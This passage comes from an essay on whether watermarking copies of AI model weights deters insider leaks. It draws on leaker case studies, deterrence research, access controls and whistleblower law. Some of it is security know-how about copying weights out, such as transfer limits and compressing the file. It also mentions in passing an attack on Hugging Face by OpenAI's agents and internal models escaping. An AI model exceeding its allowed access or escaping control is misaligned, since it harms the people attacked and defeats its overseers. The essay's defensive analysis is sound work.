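| Enthusiast seeking credit | 100 | 100% | 30 | 65 | Refrains |
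| Aggrieved employee who has resigned | 50 | 100% | 15 | 32.5 | Leaks |
| Seller | 100 | 50% | 30 | 47.5 | Refrains |
| Engineer leaving for a rival | 100 | 20% | 30 | 37 | Leaks |
| Person recruited by a state | 100 | 0% | 30 | 30 | Leaks |

An enthusiast wants other people to admire the model, and perhaps to know who released it. The employee whom Mistral blamed for the Miqu leak may have been one. A mark should deter enthusiasts well, because the leaked copy is public and they usually have careers to lose. An enthusiast may want credit under a pseudonym, but a mark could link it to their real name.

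An aggrieved employee wants to hurt the company. While still employed, they may have as much to lose as anyone, but once they resign they no longer have a job to lose, and in the example that is enough to make them leak. A developer should therefore withdraw access before telling someone they are being dismissed, and as soon as someone resigns. A more basic problem, according to Tyler, is that deterrence works for crimes people commit for money but not for those that express a feeling or arise in the heat of the moment.

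A seller can ask the buyer to keep the file private but can't enforce it, and if the buyer publishes it, the mark points to the seller. A seller who is caught may also have to give back the money. In that case they gain 40 only if they escape, so at a 30 per cent risk of being caught, their expected gain is 28 and their expected loss is 30. The logs alone would then deter them, and the mark would matter only to sellers who could hide the payment.

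An engineer leaving for a rival expects the new employer to keep the copied weights to itself. A mark in the model's behaviour could improve the developer's chance of examining the copy, because the developer can send secret prompts to the rival's public product. If the mark raises that chance from 20 to 50 per cent, the engineer's expected loss rises from 37 to 47.5, and the engineer does not take the weights. But the engineer could take know-how instead, which carries no mark.

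A person recruited by a foreign state has the least reason to worry about a mark. The state gains most by keeping the weights secret, which makes the recruit less likely to be identified. It may also offer the recruit a home beyond the reach of American courts, which reduces what the recruit would lose if identified. A developer has to rely on access controls and ordinary investigation against this person.

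Marking therefore works best when the insider weighs the risk of being identified and the developer can examine the leaked copy, but these conditions don't always occur together. Insiders who sell the weights or take them to a rival are the most likely to weigh that risk, but the developer may never find their copies. An angry employee who publishes the weights gives the developer a copy to examine, but may not have considered the risk at all.

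The table omits careless insiders because they never decide to leak. They might leave a copy on an unprotected server or send a link to the wrong person. The mark can still influence them earlier, when they choose how to store the file. A recipient who knows that a leaked copy will carry their mark has a reason to encrypt the file and delete it when the work is done. If the copy leaks anyway, the developer can use the mark to work out where to look for the security weakness.

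## Leakers who accept being identified

The fourth premise is that insiders believe a mark makes identification more likely, and that they mind being identified. An ideological leaker may not mind. Some people who leaked government secrets out of conviction announced their own names, and a mark in the file would hardly have deterred them. If such a person has access to an AI developer's weights, even a mark that works perfectly may not stop them from leaking the weights.

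People who leak out of conviction differ in how they feel about being named. Some hope to stay anonymous. Some would prefer anonymity but accept identification as a consequence of leaking. Others want the public to know who they are, because it proves they are sincere. Some accept identification only once they are somewhere the police cannot reach them.

### Winner, Ellsberg and Snowden

Reality Winner hoped to stay anonymous. In 2017 she was 25 and worked as a translator for a contractor to the US National Security Agency (NSA). She read a top-secret report on Russian military hacking of American election officials, while President Trump was publicly doubting that Russia was responsible. In CBS News' *I am not a traitor*, Winner said she had felt the American people were being misled. She printed the report, smuggled it out under her clothes and mailed it anonymously to The Intercept, a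 news website.

The Intercept sent the NSA a copy on 30 May to check that it was genuine. Creases in the pages suggested someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. Six people had accessed it, but only Winner's computer had email contact with The Intercept. FBI agents came to her home on 3 June. According to WABE's *‘I Screwed Up Royally’ Accused Leaker Confessed To FBI Agent*, she told them she was not trying to be a whistleblower, then changed her story and explained how she had taken the report. She pleaded guilty and received five years and three months in prison, the longest sentence a federal court had imposed for leaking to the media.

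The pages may also have carried a mark similar to the one proposed for model weights. Many colour laser printers print tiny yellow dots on every page to record the printer, date and time. Journalists and security experts have suggested that these dots helped to identify Winner, though the NSA's own records were probably enough. The public had known about the dots since 2004, but nothing suggests that she thought about them. Her case is therefore weak evidence of how she would have responded to an explicit warning.

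Daniel Ellsberg was willing to be identified as the source of the Pentagon Papers, and he expected to spend the rest of his life in prison. In 1969, while working at RAND, he began secretly photocopying the papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam that was about 7,000 pages long. The New York Times started publishing them in June 1971. Few people had had access to a copy, and within days a journalist named Ellsberg as the source. He hid for about two weeks while he passed copies to other newspapers, then surrendered in Boston and said he was prepared to answer for what he had done. The charges carried up to 115 years, but in 1973 a judge dismissed them because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

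Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, accepted identification once he had left the United States. He flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and gave journalists a large collection of documents about surveillance. A few days after the first articles appeared in June, he named himself in a video interview with The Guardian and said he did not expect to see home again. American prosecutors charged him that month, and he has lived in Russia ever since. He also wanted to be named to protect others. He had told the filmmaker Laura Poitras that nobody else knew of his plans, and that it would be unfair if suspicion fell on people close to him.

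### Punishment as part of the protest

None of these three sought punishment, but a long tradition of writing on civil disobedience treats accepting it as part of the act. Martin Luther King, in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), wrote that a person who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public appeal to the majority's sense of justice. He argued that people who break the law openly and accept the legal consequences show that they respect the law in general and are not acting for private gain.

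Some writers in this tradition disagree. The historian Howard Zinn argued in *Disobedience and Democracy* (1968) that a person who is right to break a law has no duty to submit to punishment for it. A leaker who shares Zinn's view could flee or hide with a clear conscience.

A per-recipient mark may even be useful to a leaker who shares King's view, because the developer's register could show that the leaker's claim to have published the weights is true.

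Publishing model weights, however, fits Rawls's account badly, because an appeal leaves the majority free to refuse. If protesters block a road, the police can clear it, and the public can decide that the protesters were wrong. Nobody can recall published weights, so the leaker has settled the question instead of asking others to reconsider it. The Pentagon Papers could not be recalled either, but they informed a decision that the public and its representatives still had to make. A person who takes the tradition seriously might therefore refuse to publish weights for reasons unrelated to being caught.

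A trial also might not give such a person the platform they hope for. CBS News reported that the espionage charge prevented Winner from telling the court what she had leaked or why. An engineer charged with stealing trade secrets could probably say more about their motive, because the prosecution has to prove intent.

### The argument that identification cannot deter them

The argument against marking, as applied to these leakers, has three premises and a conclusion:

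1. A threat deters only people who expect to be worse off if someone carries it out.
2. A mark threatens a leaker with identification and with whatever follows from it.
3. Some ideological leakers do not mind identification and have already accepted whatever follows.
4. A mark therefore cannot deter these leakers.

The first premise is close to a definition of deterrence, and the second describes what a mark does. The third is questionable because it equates being named with being punished, and a person may welcome being named but still dread the punishment.

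In the worked example, an insider values the leak at 40 and would lose 100 if identified. A mark raises the risk of identification from 30 to 65 per cent. Suppose the insider also values being named at 30, as proof of sincerity. Their net loss from identification is then 70, and the mark raises the expected loss from 21 to 45.5, still just enough to deter them. If they value being named at 70, the net loss is only 30, so even certain identification would not deter them. If they value it at more than 100, a higher chance of identification makes the leak more attractive.

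A leaker who plans to announce their name is already certain to be identified, so a mark would not deter them, however much they fear prison. The size of the penalty can still affect their decision, since a person might accept two years in prison but not twenty. Certainty usually deters more than severity, but for this group the reverse could be true. Ellsberg leaked even though he expected life in prison, which shows that for some people no available penalty is enough.

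Daniel Kokotajlo openly risked nearly $2 million of his shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public and did not take any weights, but his case suggests that a developer can't count on the threat of losing shares to restrain an employee with strong beliefs.

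### Why many of them might still be deterred

Many people with strong convictions still hide their identity. Winner did, and so did some of the AI staff who signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for the right to warn about the technology's risks. Of its 13 signatories, six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Publishing weights is far more serious than signing a letter, so if signatories fear being named, some people tempted to leak will fear it too, and a mark would put their anonymity at risk.

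Ellsberg and Snowden also needed secrecy, but only until the documents were out. Ellsberg copied papers at night over many months, and Snowden told his employer that he needed time off for medical treatment. Access logs and alarms may expose a leaker's plan while the developer can still stop it, but a mark cannot, because the developer reads it only after the leak.

Accepting publicity is also different from accepting prison. Shawn Presser hosted Meta's leaked LLaMA models under his own name, but he expected no penalty. Snowden named himself from Hong Kong. A mark makes leaking harder for people who want to be out of reach first. They have to give up their home and perhaps their family before they publish, when they might otherwise have leaked the weights anonymously and kept their job. A sudden resignation or trip abroad may also draw attention. Some will decide that the leak isn't worth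 it. The mark may make little difference to an engineer who already lives abroad.

A leaker who accepts being identified may have helpers who do not. Ellsberg's friend Anthony Russo helped him copy the Pentagon Papers, and prosecutors charged Russo too. Someone who asks a colleague to approve an export or lend a copy of the weights is asking that person to take the same risk, and the mark may identify only the colleague. A conscientious leaker may be unwilling to do this to a friend. Similarly, an employee of an outside laboratory who accepts their own punishment could still be deterred because the mark would identify the laboratory, and the developer might then cut off everyone who works there.

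Resolve may also weaken once exposure is certain. A person who imagines prison from a distance may think differently when someone explains, before they receive a file, how investigators would trace it to them. Winner first lied to the FBI, and at her sentencing she called her leak "a cruel betrayal of my nation's trust in me", but this is poor evidence of what she would have done if she had known beforehand that the NSA would find her. She was speaking to the judge about to sentence her, and after her release she told CBS News that she had acted out of love for her country.

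### What research says about conviction

Criminologists have tried to measure how many people respond to threats of punishment at all. Pogarsky (2002), in *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, divided people into acute conformists, who obey whether or not there is a penalty; deterrable people, who weigh the penalty; and incorrigible people, who offend in spite of it. He asked 412 university students to imagine deciding whether to drive home after drinking, and classed 62 per cent as deterrable and 8 per cent as incorrigible. He counted 38 per cent as unresponsive to the threat, so about 30 per cent must have been conformists, although the published abstract gives 21 per cent.

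Most of the students who ignored the threat would therefore not have driven drunk anyway. Similarly, most AI staff who would ignore a threat would probably not leak anyway, so a developer has no need to deter them. The incorrigible group matters much more to a developer than its size suggests. If one insider in 1,000 would leak whatever the risk, a group of 500 has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), and marking the copies does not change that chance.

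Pogarsky asked about drunk driving, which few people consider a duty, so his incorrigible students are not much like ideological leakers. His categories may also depend on the offence. Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr (2018), in *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types*, classified 428 convicted felons separately for drunk driving, assault and robbery, so the same person could be deterrable for one crime and incorrigible for another. An engineer who would never cheat on an expense claim might still publish weights, so a developer may not be able to find its ideological leakers by looking for dishonest employees.

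Research on moral beliefs mostly concerns people who think an offence is wrong. In a 1996 study of corporate crime, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson found that the threat of sanctions mattered mainly to people with weak moral objections, because those with strong objections did not need a threat. Similarly, Guo and Yuan's survey of employees found that personal disapproval left organisational sanctions with no significant effect. Neither study tested whether threats also deter less when people believe an offence is right.

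In experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues offered Israeli settlers and Palestinians imaginary peace deals that required a concession on something many of them regarded as sacred, such as land. Adding money or other material benefits made the participants who held it sacred oppose the deals more strongly. The experiments tested rewards for giving way rather than penalties for refusing, and they concerned an unusually bitter conflict. They still suggest that a person may resent an attempt to put a price on a conviction, which is roughly what a developer does when it makes an employee's shares depend on good behaviour.

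American spies have often betrayed secrets for reasons other than money. The Washington Times (2008) reported on a study by PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Defense Department, that covered 37 Americans known to have spied against their country since 1990. Of these, 17 had acted solely or mainly out of ideology or allegiance to a foreign power or cause, and ten for money. Before 1990, money had been the main motive of 77 spies and ideology of 22. Katherine Herbig, who wrote the study, warned that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to show a trend.

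These figures don't show that nearly half of all leakers would act on principle. The later spies were more often naturalised citizens with ties abroad, and many were loyal to another country, which is different from believing that a secret should be public. The database also includes only spies who were discovered. Spies also don't usually want the public to learn what they have taken. The CIA's *Psych of Leaking Espionage* defines leaking separately from espionage and explains that an earlier article on the psychology of spies left out leaking because it was not a leading threat at the time.

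### When punishment provokes more offences

Punishing people who act from conviction can also encourage others. In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) used a statistical model to estimate how the risk of another attack changed after each of six British measures against Irish republican violence between 1969 and 1992. The risk should have fallen if punishment deterred attackers, and risen if it caused what they call a backlash, by angering people and winning the attackers new supporters.

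A study of British measures against republican violence in Northern Ireland found more support for backlash than for deterrence. Attacks rose after three of the six measures, which the Crime and Justice Research Alliance lists as the internment of nearly 2,000 suspects, a policy of treating jailed republicans as ordinary criminals while making the local police responsible for security, and the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. Two other measures had no apparent effect. Only Operation Motorman, a deployment of more than 30,000 troops, preceded a fall in attacks.

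The study cannot prove that the measures caused these changes, since other events in the conflict may have affected the violence. Its setting is also very different from an AI company. Republican fighters belonged to organisations with recruits and sympathisers in their communities, while an ideological leaker may act alone. The nearest equivalent of a backlash would be a colleague who had never thought of leaking but did so out of anger at how the company treated the first leaker.

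A mark might make anger among staff less likely. Internment detained large numbers of suspects, while a readable mark identifies one copy and spares colleagues who had nothing to do with the leak. But the mark would not calm them if the developer searched everyone's messages or dismissed a popular colleague without explaining why.

Unlike the other measures, Operation Motorman made attacks harder to carry out as well as riskier, because troops occupied areas that the authorities had not controlled. If attacks fell partly because they were harder to carry out, the case supports access controls at least as much as it supports threats.

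### Convictions that might lead someone to publish weights

The most obvious conviction is that powerful AI should be available to everyone. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a version of this argument in a July 2026 letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, which is described in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They wrote that such models increase transparency, and that people defending against cyberattacks need tools as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face had recently used open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on closed models blocked some of the work. The companies were defending a developer's right to publish its own weights, not anyone else's right to do so. But an engineer who accepts their reasons may feel that a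 closed developer is withholding something the public needs.

Another possible motive is distrust of concentrated power. An insider might fear that one company, or the government that controls it, will use a model nobody else has to dominate rivals or citizens. Publishing the weights would end the monopoly on that model, but the company could still keep its next model to itself. Large companies and governments also have the computing power to run far more copies than anyone else, so the leak might help other powerful organisations more than ordinary people.

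Alarm about a laboratory's conduct is the motive most likely to have grown in 2026. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and an open letter calling for control over the pace of AI development. Employees who share this alarm have little reason to publish the weights of a model they consider dangerous, unless they believe that only independent testing will reveal what it can do. Even then, giving outside evaluators access would largely serve the same purpose.

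There appears to be no publicly documented case of an insider leaking closed weights because of any of these convictions. Nobody has established why the LLaMA leaker posted the models, and Mistral blamed the Miqu leak on enthusiasm. The criminal complaint against the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder contains no explanation of what he wanted the recordings for, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

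This record is only slightly reassuring. Developers have held very valuable closed weights for just a few years, and a case they handled privately might never become known. The record also doesn't show whether ideological leakers are rare, afraid or unable to copy the weights.

### Taking away the opportunity

Access controls work even against a leaker who is willing to go to prison, because the leaker still has to copy about a terabyte of data out of the developer's systems. If the developer limits transfers from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, copying the whole file would take more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The leaker could shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing the weights less precisely, but copying it would still take almost three days.

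Ellsberg spent months photocopying, which shows that slowing a patient person down doesn't stop them unless somebody is watching. Winner's leak was much smaller, and she could print and remove the report without asking anyone. Requiring a second employee's approval forces an ideological leaker to deceive a colleague or find one who shares their beliefs, and asking around is risky.

These controls are weakest against the few engineers who need access to the whole file for their work, whom Anthropic excludes from its own security claims. A mark cannot deter an engineer who accepts being identified. The developer can reduce the number of people with this access and check whether each still needs it, but some will need it for as long as the developer keeps working on the model.

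### Giving people a lawful alternative

The calculation so far compares leaking with doing nothing, but someone with a grievance may have other choices. Suppose an alarmed employee values a leak at 120 and would certainly be identified and lose 100. They would still gain 20 by leaking, so the mark would not deter them. Suppose they could also report the problem to a regulator, which would achieve half as much and be worth 60. If the company would dismiss them for reporting and they would lose 70 as a result, they would be better off leaking. If the law protected them from dismissal, they would gain the full 60 by reporting and would choose that instead. These numbers are invented, but they show how protection for whistleblowers could prevent a leak that certain identification could not.

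A reporting channel works only if employees believe that someone will act on their reports. Ellsberg offered the Pentagon Papers to senators before giving them to a newspaper, but the senators did not release them.

American law protects some disclosures of trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, under which a developer can sue a leaker, also gives employees and contractors immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. An engineer who posts weights on a public website meets none of these conditions. An engineer who gave a regulator a copy in confidence, to prove that the company had lied about the model, might have a claim to immunity. However, the act does not excuse breaking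 into a system to get the file.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers from retaliation if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it covers safety disclosures only if the risk is "catastrophic", which means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53. Reports must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a person inside the company who has the power to deal with them. The law does not list the public as a recipient, so it offers no defence to someone who publishes weights.

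No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Separate statutes protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but most warnings about AI safety fall outside them. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government that the model was dangerous. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee, because the danger might not have involved a legal violation.

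The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating over what to add to that bill at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

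Legal 500 explains that the act would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a company's AI technology. An employee who believed that the weights were badly protected could then report it without fear of dismissal. But the act protects people from retaliation for reporting information, and it would not give the employee a right to publish the weights to prove the point, even if they honestly believed the danger was real.

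Contractors may be less well protected than employees. Legal 500 lists independent contractors among the people Grassley's act would cover, but Sayidali and colleagues describe their inclusion as an improvement made in the defence-bill version. Without waiting for Congress, a developer can promise in its own contracts not to punish staff, contractors or outside evaluators who take a safety concern to a regulator, and can name the officials they may contact.

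Lawful channels will do most for people who are alarmed about what a company is doing. They offer little to someone who believes that everyone should have the weights, because that person has no hidden wrongdoing to report. A developer could partly satisfy such people by publishing older models or letting more researchers study the current one. If they would accept only the newest weights and would gladly be identified as the leaker, the developer has to make sure they cannot copy them.
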